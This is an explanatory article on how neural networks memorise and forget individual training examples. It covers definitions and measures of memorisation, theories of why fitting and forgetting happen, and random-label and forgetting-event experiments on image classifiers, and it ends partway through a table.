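# How neural networks memorise and forget training examples during training

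## Memorising and forgetting a training example: definitions and measures

People judge a neural network mainly by how it does on examples outside its training data. Much of what it learns is general, but some of it concerns a single example. Researchers say that a network has memorised a training example when it gets the example right because that example was in the training data, and would probably get it wrong otherwise. Within one training run, a network can learn the answer to an example, lose it a few thousand steps later, and learn it again.

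Researchers study memorisation partly because of privacy and copyright, since language models sometimes reproduce their training text word for word. The rest of the interest comes from learning theory, since image classifiers fit even wrongly labelled pictures and still do well on new ones. In their survey *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that "memorisation" has no widely adopted definition and that many papers use it to mean just learning or fitting.

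### The vocabulary of training

A network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights and written together as $\theta$. An image classifier takes a picture and gives a probability for each possible label. A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. For the networks discussed here, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so a probability near 1 gives a loss near 0, 0.5 gives 0.693, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss on a passage is the average over its tokens.

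Training starts from random weights and repeats one small operation. The training program draws a batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch (the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change), and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, describe this gradient step, which in symbols is

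$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L_B(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

where $B$ is the current batch, $\nabla L_B$ is the gradient of the loss on it, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the move. Many training recipes add weight decay, which also multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step, so that any weight the loss does not hold in place drifts towards zero. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. Held-out data are examples that the researchers keep out of training for comparison.

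Only the current batch appears in the formula. When an example is not in the batch, its loss still changes, but only as a side effect of steps that lower the loss on other examples.

How long an example stays out of the batch depends on the kind of training. Image classifiers typically train for many epochs, or full passes through the data. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained theirs on the ImageNet photograph collection for 90 epochs of roughly 5,000 steps each, so each picture appeared 90 times. Their language model made one pass over its text, which is roughly the norm for language models, though duplicated text does come back. But in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) used 60 epochs on a smaller text collection because they wanted the models to fit it closely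 enough for memorisation to show. One can therefore ask whether a classifier forgets an example between repeats, while for a language model the natural question is whether one exposure leaves a trace that survives the rest of training.

### Four measures of memorisation

The crudest measure is accuracy on the training example. For a picture, it is 1 if the network's most probable label matches the given label and 0 otherwise. For a passage, it is the share of tokens that the network ranks first, given the true preceding text. A high value shows that the network fits the example, but not why. Wei and colleagues make this criticism of a published measure called "exact memorization", which is the same as training accuracy.

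A finer measure compares the example's loss with the loss on held-out data. *OVIG* (2026), which concerns ways of checking what data a training run really used, defines such a score for an example $d$ and weights $W$:

$$M(d, W) = \bar{L}_{\text{held-out}}(W) - L(d, W)$$

The first term is the average loss over the held-out set and the second is the loss on the example, so a positive score means that the example is easier for the network than the average unseen one. However, many examples have a low loss whether or not the network trained on them. Jagielski and colleagues discuss the same problem for membership inference, the attempt to tell from a network's outputs whether an example was in its training data. Lesci and colleagues avoid it by averaging over whole batches, where the easy and hard examples balance out, provided that the batches and the held-out set are random draws from the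 same source. The result then describes a batch rather than a single example.

Counterfactual memorisation deals with difficulty head on. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined it, for a given training algorithm, dataset and labelled example $i$, as a difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{mem}(i) = p_{\text{with}}(i) - p_{\text{without}}(i)$$

The first term is the probability that a network trained on the full training set gives the example its label, and the second is the same probability when the example is left out of the training set. Feldman treats a label as memorised when the difference exceeds a fixed constant, such as 0.5. An example left out of training is like any other unseen example, so memorisation averaged over the training set equals, in expectation, training accuracy minus test accuracy. A classifier with 100% accuracy on its training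 data and 80% on new data has an average memorisation of 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea to text by replacing the probability of a correct label with any performance measure; they used per-token accuracy. Estimating the second term directly requires training many networks on different subsets of the data. Lesci and colleagues also define the quantity at every checkpoint $c$, which makes their version the one suited to following memorisation over time. They write it as $\tau_{x,c} = Y_c(x; g) - Y_c(x; \infty)$, which is performance on $x$ after training on it at step $g$, minus performance had training never included it.

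The last measure, extractability, applies only to models that generate text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string as extractable with $k$ tokens of context if it follows some $k$-token prefix in the training data and the model produces it when prompted with that prefix under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. In the paper's example, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and the number is extractable if the model continues "My phone number is" with the right number. Prompt and continuation lengths vary between studies. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) uses 32 tokens for each, and also computes a graded score, the share of continuation tokens that match the training text.

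Extractability does not account for how well a model would perform without training on the example. Lesci and colleagues interpret it as counterfactual memorisation with that term implicitly set to zero. This assumption is reasonable for long, intricate strings but poor for short or predictable ones. Carlini and colleagues had already checked this by taking prompts from the training data of GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and giving them to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages exactly, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists similar examples, such as the alphabet, consecutive dates in December, and the American presidents with their terms of office.

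Requiring longer continuations is the main way to exclude text that a model reproduces only because it is predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) prompted the language model OLMo 2 32B with Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages. The test's false-positive rate, based on the later passages, was 1.84%, so predictability could explain about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50-token continuations, the two rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%.

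### One phrase, one passage and one picture

A hypothetical experiment shows how far the measures can disagree. Researchers train many networks with and without each of three examples, then average the results. The examples are the opening of a software licence that appears in thousands of files, a paragraph of town council minutes that appears once, and a photograph of a cat labelled "dog". For the licence, the researchers remove only one copy.

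| | Licence text | Council minutes | Cat labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, trained with the example | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy, trained without it | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Loss on the example | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Mean held-out loss | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.60 |
| Held-out loss minus the example's loss | 2.48 | 1.60 | 0.50 |
| Counterfactual memorisation | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Extractable | yes | no | does not apply |

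The loss comparison ranks the licence first and the photograph last, although losses on text and on pictures are not on the same scale. Counterfactual memorisation reverses the order. The licence is perfectly extractable, but deleting one copy changes nothing because the other copies remain. The model's predictions for the minutes depend heavily on their one appearance in the training data, but the minutes fail the extraction test. A continuation is extractable only if the model ranks every token first, and here one in five is wrong. The network can only have learned the label "dog" for the photograph from that one example, because everything else in the dataset points to "cat".

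Real data show the same pattern for text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) looked for passages that a one-billion-parameter OLMo model could complete word for word, and found many licences and other boilerplate. Zhang and colleagues found that, among about 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates in the training set, those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower counterfactual memorisation (correlation −0.39). Measures based on matching generated text against the training data instead rise with repetition.

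Even counterfactual memorisation depends on the performance measure used to compute it. For the council minutes, it is 0.45 with per-token accuracy but zero with exact recall of the whole paragraph, because the model fails at exact recall whether or not it was trained on them.

### What counts as forgetting

The definition of forgetting depends on the measure. For accuracy, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, defined a forgetting event as the network classifying an example correctly at one step and wrongly at the next. Checking every example after every step would take too much computation, so they checked each one only when it came up in a batch, which makes their counts lower bounds. For extractability, a model has forgotten a passage if it reproduces it at one checkpoint but not at a later one.

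A fall in either of the two difference measures does not always mean that the network has forgotten the example. $M(d, W)$ falls when the example's own loss rises, but also when the held-out loss improves and the example's loss stays the same. Counterfactual memorisation can fall because other documents contain the same text. If later training documents quote the council minutes, a network trained without the original will learn them too, and the difference will shrink towards zero even though the network trained with the original predicts them as well as before. It is clearer to reserve "forgetting" for a rise in the example's own loss, or a drop in its recall, after the network had learned it.

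Jagielski and colleagues use a stricter standard from privacy research. They say a training algorithm has forgotten an example if, a given number of steps after last using it, an attack that tries to detect or extract the example has a success rate no higher than a chosen threshold. A network can start misclassifying a picture and still retain detectable traces of it, so an example forgotten in Toneva's sense may not be forgotten in this one.

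Counterfactual memorisation compares networks trained on different data, while a forgetting event compares two moments of the same training run, so one is not simply the reverse of the other. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) describes its notion of memorisation as "not directly related" to Toneva's notion of forgetting. A mislabelled photograph can score high on both measures, because a network can forget it many times during training and still have memorised it by the end.

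Two related ideas have similar names. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of performance on a whole earlier task when a network trains on a new one. Unlearning is a deliberate intervention to remove the influence of particular examples from a network, for instance after a user asks for their data to be deleted.

### Sudden changes from smooth ones

The choice of measure affects how sudden a change in memorisation appears during training. Suppose a model gives 49 of the 50 tokens in a continuation a probability of 0.99, and the remaining one 0.45, with a rival token at 0.50. Greedy decoding picks the rival, so the passage is not extractable and counts as "not memorised". Some steps later, the correct token's probability has risen to 0.51 and the passage counts as "memorised". The average loss has fallen only from 0.026 to 0.023, which would be hard to notice on a plot. The same change in reverse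 would look like sudden forgetting if measured by extractability.

*How LoRA Remembers?* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trained small add-on modules to store texts exactly. A token with a probability above 0.5, which is a loss below $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, must be the model's first choice, because no other token can have a higher probability. A token below 0.5 may still be the first choice if the remaining probability is spread across enough other tokens. Some of the texts had an average loss close to zero but almost no correct recall, because an error at one low-probability token disrupted everything generated after it. In one set of experiments, a single position accounted for 28% of the failures.

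A passage that fails the greedy test may still be easy to extract from the model. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, describe a case in which the language model Pythia 12B ranked each of the first 36 tokens of a continuation as most probable but ranked the 37th second, so greedy decoding chose a wrong token there. With random sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole continuation, which means it would take about six attempts on average. They propose reporting that probability instead of a yes-or-no result.

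A model can memorise far more text than it is likely to reproduce. Cooper and colleagues counted text from *The Da Vinci Code* as memorised by Llama 3.1 70B if the model gave it a higher probability than any comparable passage in a later book by the same author. By that standard the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A fall in the number of extractable passages may therefore mean only that the text has become harder to retrieve.

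In the debate about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that a discontinuous score can produce a sharp jump where a smooth score changes gradually. The choice of cutoff also matters when memorisation is measured by loss. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) counts an example as memorised once its loss is low and stable. Changing the loss threshold changed when examples counted as memorised, but the trends that followed stayed the same.

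Some jumps may be more than artefacts of the measure, though. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaces exact match with the largest loss on any single token, which cannot jump unless some token's loss does, and models trained on addition still fell into two separate clusters. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports turning points on multiple-choice exams that remained after a switch to continuous scores. Jumps in memorisation can be tested the same way, by plotting a continuous measure next to the yes-or-no one. *Hubble* (2025), a suite of language models with passages planted in their training data, provides curves for one such continuous measure, log-likelihood. For passages inserted 256 times, it rose while the insertions continued, peaked when they ended, and then decayed over the following checkpoints.

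The choice of threshold matters most when researchers compare the timing of memorisation with a curve for the whole network, such as Fisher information (how strongly the outputs react to small changes in the weights) or the local learning coefficient (a measure of a solution's effective complexity). If the date of a memorisation event depends on the threshold, then a bend in one of those curves at about the same time is weak evidence that the two are connected.

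## Why training fits single examples and later loses them

Feldman argued that fitting a one-off example is often useful, even though the same example will hardly ever come up in a test. His argument covers what a good learner should end up with, but not the steps of training, so explaining how a network loses an example takes a different kind of theory, about gradients and weight decay.

### The long-tail argument

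Photographs of birds include common species in ordinary poses, but also a great many rare combinations of species, angle and light. Feldman models a dataset as a mixture of $N$ such subpopulations, each with one correct label, and assumes the following:

- The frequencies have a long tail: a few subpopulations are common and very many are rare.
- The learner does not know in advance which subpopulations are the rare ones.
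- For many subpopulations, the learner cannot work out the label from the rest of the data and needs to see at least one example.
- Fitting an example tends to give the same label to the rest of its subpopulation. Feldman calls this coupling.

In a training set of $n$ examples, many subpopulations then appear exactly once. Some of these singletons come from subpopulations with a frequency of around $1/n$, which are quite likely to appear again at test time. Others come from subpopulations so rare that they will almost never appear again. The learner cannot tell the two kinds apart from one example each, so it has to fit all of them to benefit from the useful ones.

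The main inequality puts a price on not doing so:

$$\text{err}(A) \;\ge\; \text{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons that } A \text{ gets wrong}]$$

Here $\text{err}(A)$ is the expected test error of the learning algorithm $A$, and $\text{opt}$ is the lowest error that any algorithm could reach. The price per singleton is

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

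where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. This is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared once in $n$ draws. A mistake on a subpopulation adds exactly its frequency to the test error, which is why $\tau_1$ is the right price. If coupling is imperfect, the price shrinks in proportion.

Suppose half the data come from $n/2$ subpopulations of frequency $1/n$, and the other half from $n^2/2$ subpopulations of frequency $1/n^2$. About $0.18n$ of the more common subpopulations and $0.5n$ of the rarer ones will appear exactly once, so only about 27% of the singletons are worth fitting, and $\tau_1$ is roughly $0.27/n$. For a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$, Feldman calculates that $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$ when $N = n = 50{,}000$. Singletons make up about 17% of that dataset.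 With ten classes, a learner that fails to fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimal 15%.

The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If a singleton's label is more likely to be right than any alternative, fitting it is the best policy, even though the learner will sometimes memorise a wrong label. Fitting a wrong label in a well-represented subpopulation can do harm, because the other examples reveal the right answer. The argument also depends on there being subpopulations with frequencies near $1/n$. Without them, $\tau_1$ is negligible, and a learner can ignore the singletons with almost no increase in error, however many there are.

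Feldman cites indirect evidence from differentially private training, which formally limits the influence of any single example. It reached 98% accuracy on the MNIST handwritten digits and 82.7% on the SVHN house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for ordinary training. The theory predicts lower accuracy, but private training changes other things too. Retraining networks without particular examples is a better test, and it also gives estimates of how long the tail is in real data.

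### When memorising is unnecessary, and when it does harm

Feldman's theory concerns labels, but language models retain much more of an example than its label. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) count the bits of information that a trained model retains about its training examples, beyond what it has learned about the source they came from. In one of their problems, the learner must recognise points from a Gaussian cluster in $d$ dimensions after seeing $n$ points from it. One point is enough for reasonable accuracy, but any learner that achieves this must retain on the order of $d$ bits about that point, most of them irrelevant to the task. With $n$ points, the requirement falls to the order of $d/n$. In another problem, it falls much faster, as $d/2^{2n}$. So a model that has seen more examples of the same kind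 can drop the details of each one and still be accurate.

Researchers disagree about how widely such results apply. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) finds that good generalisation does not require memorisation in certain convex problems, although earlier work had suggested that it did. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes it as unclear whether the results showing that memorisation is necessary carry over to typical datasets. I read these results to mean that memorisation is necessary only to the extent that the data have a tail the learner cannot predict from the rest.

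Memorising can also help in ways that Feldman's model leaves out. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained networks to add up three pictured digits, and inserted characters from another collection that each appeared only once. Networks that processed each picture separately could then handle new inputs containing two of these characters, provided they had memorised the characters. When strong weight decay prevented memorisation, performance dropped.

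Memorisation does the clearest harm when the training data contains misleading shortcuts. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier for cows and camels whose training photographs mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier learns the background first because that is easier. If it cannot memorise the exceptions, the remaining errors force it to learn what the animals look like. If each picture has enough detail unique to it, the classifier can memorise the few cows on sand instead. The training loss then reaches zero, leaving no gradient to push the classifier towards learning the animals' features. Bayat and colleagues prove this for a linear model. In their experiments on Waterbirds, a benchmark with similarly misleading backgrounds, an ordinary network averaged 97.3% accuracy but reached 72.6% on its worst group.

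### Interference between examples

A network can lose an example even when keeping it would be useful, because each step serves only the current batch. Let $g_x$ and $g_z$ be the gradients of the loss on examples $x$ and $z$. A step on $z$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_z$. For a small move $\delta$, the loss on $x$ changes by about $g_x \cdot \delta$, so

$$\Delta L_x \approx -\eta\, g_x \cdot g_z$$

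Learning $z$ improves the model's performance on $x$ if the dot product is positive, worsens it if the dot product is negative, and leaves it unchanged if the dot product is zero.

Take a network with two weights, a learning rate of 0.1, and loss gradients $g_x = (1, 2)$ for example $x$ and $g_z = (1, -1)$ for example $z$. A step on $x$ changes the loss on $x$ by $-0.1 \times (1 + 4) = -0.5$. A step on $z$ changes the loss on $x$ by $-0.1 \times (1 - 2) = +0.1$. If the gradients stay fixed, five steps on $z$ cancel the gain from one step on $x$.

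But gradients change as the weights change. Suppose the loss on $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ and the weights start at $(1, 2)$, which gives the same $g_x$. The loss starts at 2.5 and falls to 2.025 after the step on $x$. Four steps on $z$ then raise it to 2.545, so the gain is lost one step earlier than the formula predicts. The formula omits a curvature term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 g_z^\top H_x g_z$, where $H_x$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on $x$.

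Curvature matters most for examples that the network already fits well. When the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.999, $g_x$ is close to zero, so to first order, training on other examples barely changes the loss on $x$. The loss first rises through the curvature term. As it rises, the gradient grows again, and first-order interference becomes the main effect. The loss on a well-fitted example may therefore stay low for a while and then rise quickly.

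AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, complicates the formula further because it rescales each coordinate of the gradient by its recent size and adds momentum, a running average of earlier gradients. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) use an exact version instead in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They average the gradient of $x$ along the straight line between the old and new weights, and take its dot product with the actual update. The result splits into contributions from each example in the batch, from momentum and from weight decay. The released checkpoints of the Pythia models lack the optimiser's internal state, so for those models they simulated the updates and omitted momentum, which makes the decomposition less exact.

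### Why some memories last

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly orthogonal. The magnitude of their cosine is typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, or about 0.00003 for a billion weights. If a network stores two unrelated details along such directions, training on one barely affects the other. The remaining interference has a random sign and partly cancels, so 10,000 steps do about 100 times the damage of one step instead of 10,000 times.

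Real gradients are not random, since texts share words and pictures share edges and textures. But the details specific to one example may overlap little with other examples. Eichin and colleagues give this as the reason language models can keep some rare sequences without "continued repair". They base this explanation on the gradient alignment they measured in Pythia.

The drawback for such a memory is that no other example will rebuild it as weight decay wears it down. AdamW's update is

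$$\theta_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\hat{g}_t$$

where $\lambda$ is the decay setting and $\hat{g}_t$ is the rescaled gradient with momentum. As *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) points out, this makes the weights a moving average of past updates, in which older updates count for exponentially less. Gradients from new data keep restoring the components that many examples use. A component that only one example uses just fades, and after $T$ steps at a constant learning rate a fraction $(1 - \eta\lambda)^T$ is left. According to *Straight to Zero* (2025), language-model training typically sets $\lambda$ to 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.0003, the half-life is

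$$\frac{\ln 2}{\eta\lambda} = \frac{0.693}{0.0003 \times 0.1} \approx 23{,}000 \text{ steps}$$

Training runs usually lower the learning rate towards the end. At a rate of 0.00003, the half-life is 231,000 steps, so the model barely forgets text from the last part of a run.

Exact recall can fail suddenly even when the stored weights decay gradually. Suppose the stored component adds 5 points to the correct token's score, while the rest of the network scores another token 1 point higher. The correct token still ranks first until the component has shrunk to a fifth of its size, which takes 2.3 half-lives, or about 54,000 steps. After that, the other token ranks first and exact recall fails.

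Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, tested whether weight decay explains forgetting. They took a small language model that had repeatedly seen benchmark questions and continued training it with four weight decay settings. Stronger decay made it forget faster. But the model always forgot faster than weight decay alone would predict, and it forgot even with no weight decay. So weight decay cannot be the only cause, and interference is the obvious candidate for the rest.

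Bordt and colleagues treat the decay curve as a rough limit on how long a model remembers. Extrapolating from it, they estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. Early data can still affect a model indirectly by changing the later course of training.

Two other studies broadly fit the decay account. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), the gap between training and validation loss in one-billion-parameter models shrank steadily as weight decay increased. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) evaluated final models on the data from each stage of their training and found similar curves whenever $1/(\eta\lambda)$ was similar. Both studies report averages over a lot of text, which could hide large differences between examples.

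### Repetition as repair

A further step on an example can undo damage from either interference or decay. In the two-weight example with fixed gradients, the fit to $x$ holds steady if $x$ returns after every five steps on $z$, and worsens if it returns less often. Repeated exposure can balance decay in a similar way. If each exposure adds an amount $a$ to a stored component and exposures come one half-life apart, the component settles at $2a$ just after each exposure and $a$ just before the next.

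The spacing of repeats should matter as well as their number. When repeats come in quick succession, the later ones add little, because the network already fits the example and the gradient from it is small. Bordt and colleagues found that the model overfitted most to questions spread evenly through training, and less to questions concentrated near the end.

They also found that forgetting levelled off when they switched from new text to repeating the same 100 million tokens. Interference can explain this, since the gradients from the repeated text shrink once the model fits it, whereas with decay alone the forgetting would have continued.

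### Which fitted directions are easily lost

Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, study whether a trained network's weights stay near their solution or escape when each further step lowers the loss on the examples to keep and raises it on the examples to remove. Near the solution, they treat the loss on each example $i$ as a quadratic bowl with curvature matrix $H_i$.

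The answer depends on coherence, or how far different examples' bowls are steep in the same directions. For a single set of $n$ examples, the measure is

$$\sigma = \frac{\lambda_{\max}(S)}{\max_i \lambda_{\max}(H_i)}, \qquad S_{ij} = \|H_i^{1/2} H_j^{1/2}\|_F$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If every example has the same curvature along just one direction, $\sigma$ equals $n$ when they all share that direction, and 1 when their directions are orthogonal. Chang and Khanna extend this to pairs of kept and removed examples, and prove that the weights escape once the combined curvature exceeds a threshold proportional to $\sigma$. Low coherence makes escape easier.

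They then apply the result to data in which each input combines a shared signal with private noise. When the noise dominates, the network fits the noise. Coherence is then low because the noise directions are nearly orthogonal between examples. They conclude that heavier memorisation makes forgetting easier. In a test on a larger image classifier, they added noise to the training pictures to force more memorisation. After 450 unlearning steps, the loss on the removed pictures averaged 5.6 with the strongest noise and 2.5 with the weakest (standard deviations were about 2).

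The support for this is modest. The theorem about noise compares only upper bounds on coherence, and the bounds for pure noise and pure signal differ by at most a factor of two. The theory also concerns deliberate removal of examples, whereas ordinary training is not designed to raise the loss on an old example.

The result can be reconciled with the idea that nearly orthogonal memories last. Because such a memory overlaps little with the rest of the data, training steps on other examples do not disturb it, but they also do not restore it if weight decay or deliberate unlearning weakens it. Applied to ordinary training, this explanation is a conjecture that goes beyond what Chang and Khanna prove.

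### What each account predicts

Lowering the learning rate slows both interference from other examples and weight decay, so if forgetting changes with the learning rate, we can't tell which of the two is responsible. It is more informative to change the weight decay coefficient $\lambda$ alone, or to check whether the forgotten examples are the ones whose gradients conflict with those of the rest of the data.

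| Account | Which examples | When | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tail | Networks need to fit rare examples that they cannot predict from the rest | No prediction about timing | Removing memorised examples does not hurt accuracy on similar rare test cases |
| Interference | Networks lose examples that conflict with others, such as mislabelled or ambiguous ones | During steps on conflicting data, even without weight decay | Forgetting is unrelated to gradient alignment |
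| Weight decay | Stored details that no other data support all fade at the same relative rate | Half-life of $0.693/(\eta\lambda)$ steps | One-off memories survive many half-lives, or changing $\lambda$ has no effect |
| Repair by repetition | Networks lose examples with long gaps between repeats | Between repeats, with recovery at each one | Bunched repeats last as long as spaced ones |
| Low coherence | Networks lose private details before shared patterns | When something pushes the weights off the solution | Shared patterns disappear just as easily |

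## Image classifiers followed example by example

Single examples are easy to follow in an image classifier because each picture has one label and comes back every epoch. At each check, a program can record a 1 for every picture the network gets right and a 0 for every picture it gets wrong. Before researchers kept such logs, they ran a cruder experiment in which they trained networks on pictures with random labels. Nothing else in the data predicts a random label, so a network can fit it only by memorising it.

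### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, worked mainly with CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They replaced every label with a random one that stayed the same in every epoch, so a photograph of a frog might always be labelled "truck". They kept the learning rate schedule they had used for the true labels, and switched off regularisers, which are methods such as weight decay that discourage overfitting.

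A small Inception network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing. With the true labels and no regularisers, the same network reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy. The gap between training and test accuracy, which is the average counterfactual memorisation, is about 0.90 for the random labels and 0.14 for the true ones. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million pictures and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. It still fitted 91.18% with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

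The networks also fitted pictures of pure noise, and they began fitting these sooner than real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise pictures lie further apart than photographs of the same class, which makes it easier for the networks to give them different labels.

They also give a simple construction that can fit any labels at all. Take $n$ inputs with $d$ coordinates each, project them onto a line along some vector $a$, and put them in order. Then use the network

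$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(a \cdot x - b_j,\, 0)$$

with each threshold $b_j$ just below the $j$-th point. The first point activates only the first unit, so $w_1$ sets its output. The second point activates the first two units, so $w_2$ can correct whatever the first unit contributes, and so on up the line. The network needs $2n + d$ weights. For CIFAR-10, which Zhang and colleagues cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is 102,352, about a sixteenth of what the small Inception network has. Gradient descent need not find this particular solution, but capacity is clearly no obstacle.

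*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the result troubled learning theorists. The classical explanation for good test accuracy was that a network can express only a limited set of functions. If that were so, training error would have been high on random labels. Instead, it stayed low while test error rose, so the limit on what the network can express can't explain why it generalises on real labels.

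*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that trained first on CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels and then on fresh pictures. The first stage sometimes helped the second, so the networks had learned something about the pictures themselves as well as memorising the labels. In other settings it hurt the second stage, because the later layers had become too specialised.

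### Shared patterns before noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested whether networks memorise real data in the same way as noise. If they did, every example would be about equally hard to learn. The researchers trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starts and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. When the inputs were noise, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. With real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time.

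Arpit and colleagues then randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels. Accuracy on clean validation data peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as it fitted the wrong labels. They also measured the share of pictures whose predicted label flips after a tiny change to the pixels (at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 255). This share rose steeply as the network fitted the wrong labels, which suggests that it was forming many more class boundaries close to the data.

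*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports when the two phases occur in multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network. At epoch 5, the networks still predicted the true label for 96.3% of the mislabelled examples when 20% of the labels were wrong, and for 82.8% when 80% were wrong. By then, they had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels in every case. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete by epochs 18 to 23. After 200 epochs, the networks had memorised 96% to 98% of the wrong labels.

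Wei and colleagues explain the order through gradients. Gradients from wrong labels point in inconsistent directions and largely cancel, while those from the shared patterns of a class point the same way. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 cat photographs have random wrong labels from nine other classes. Early on, 800 photographs push the network towards "cat" and only about 22 push it towards each of the other classes. Once the network answers "cat" for all of them, the 800 correctly labelled photographs have small gradients. Most of the remaining loss comes from the 200 mislabelled ones, so the network can then lower its loss mainly by memorising them.

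This order is not universal. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks trained on modular arithmetic with some wrong answers fitted the wrong answers before the right ones when every step used the whole training set. So did a three-layer network trained on the MNIST digits. The proposed reason is that a wrong label can receive a larger gradient per example than a correct one. Learning patterns first is therefore best treated as a common result of ordinary training on small batches.

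Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisers are neither necessary nor sufficient for good test accuracy. Arpit and colleagues found that regularisers can greatly slow the memorisation of random labels with little effect on learning from real data, and that dropout does this best. Both can be true, because a network that could eventually fit random labels may not do so within a given training run.

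### Counting forgetting events

Experiments with random labels show what a network can memorise, but averaging over thousands of examples reveals little about the history of any one picture. Toneva and colleagues recorded that history during ordinary training. Each time a picture came up in a batch, their program tested the current network on it and compared the result with the previous one before taking the gradient step. Each test therefore followed about an epoch of training on other pictures, when the effect of the last step on that picture had had the most time to fade.

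The count depends on the checking interval. Suppose that a check after every step would give

$$0\;1\;1\;0\;1\;0\;0\;1\;1\;1\;0\;1$$

A forgetting event is a 1 followed by a 0, so there are three, after steps 3, 5 and 10. A program that checks less often sees fewer:

| Steps checked | Record | Forgetting events |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 | 2 |
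| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 1 0 0 1 1 1 | 1 |
| 3, 6, 9, 12 | 1 0 1 1 | 1 |
| 1, 4, 7, 10 | 0 0 0 1 | 0 |

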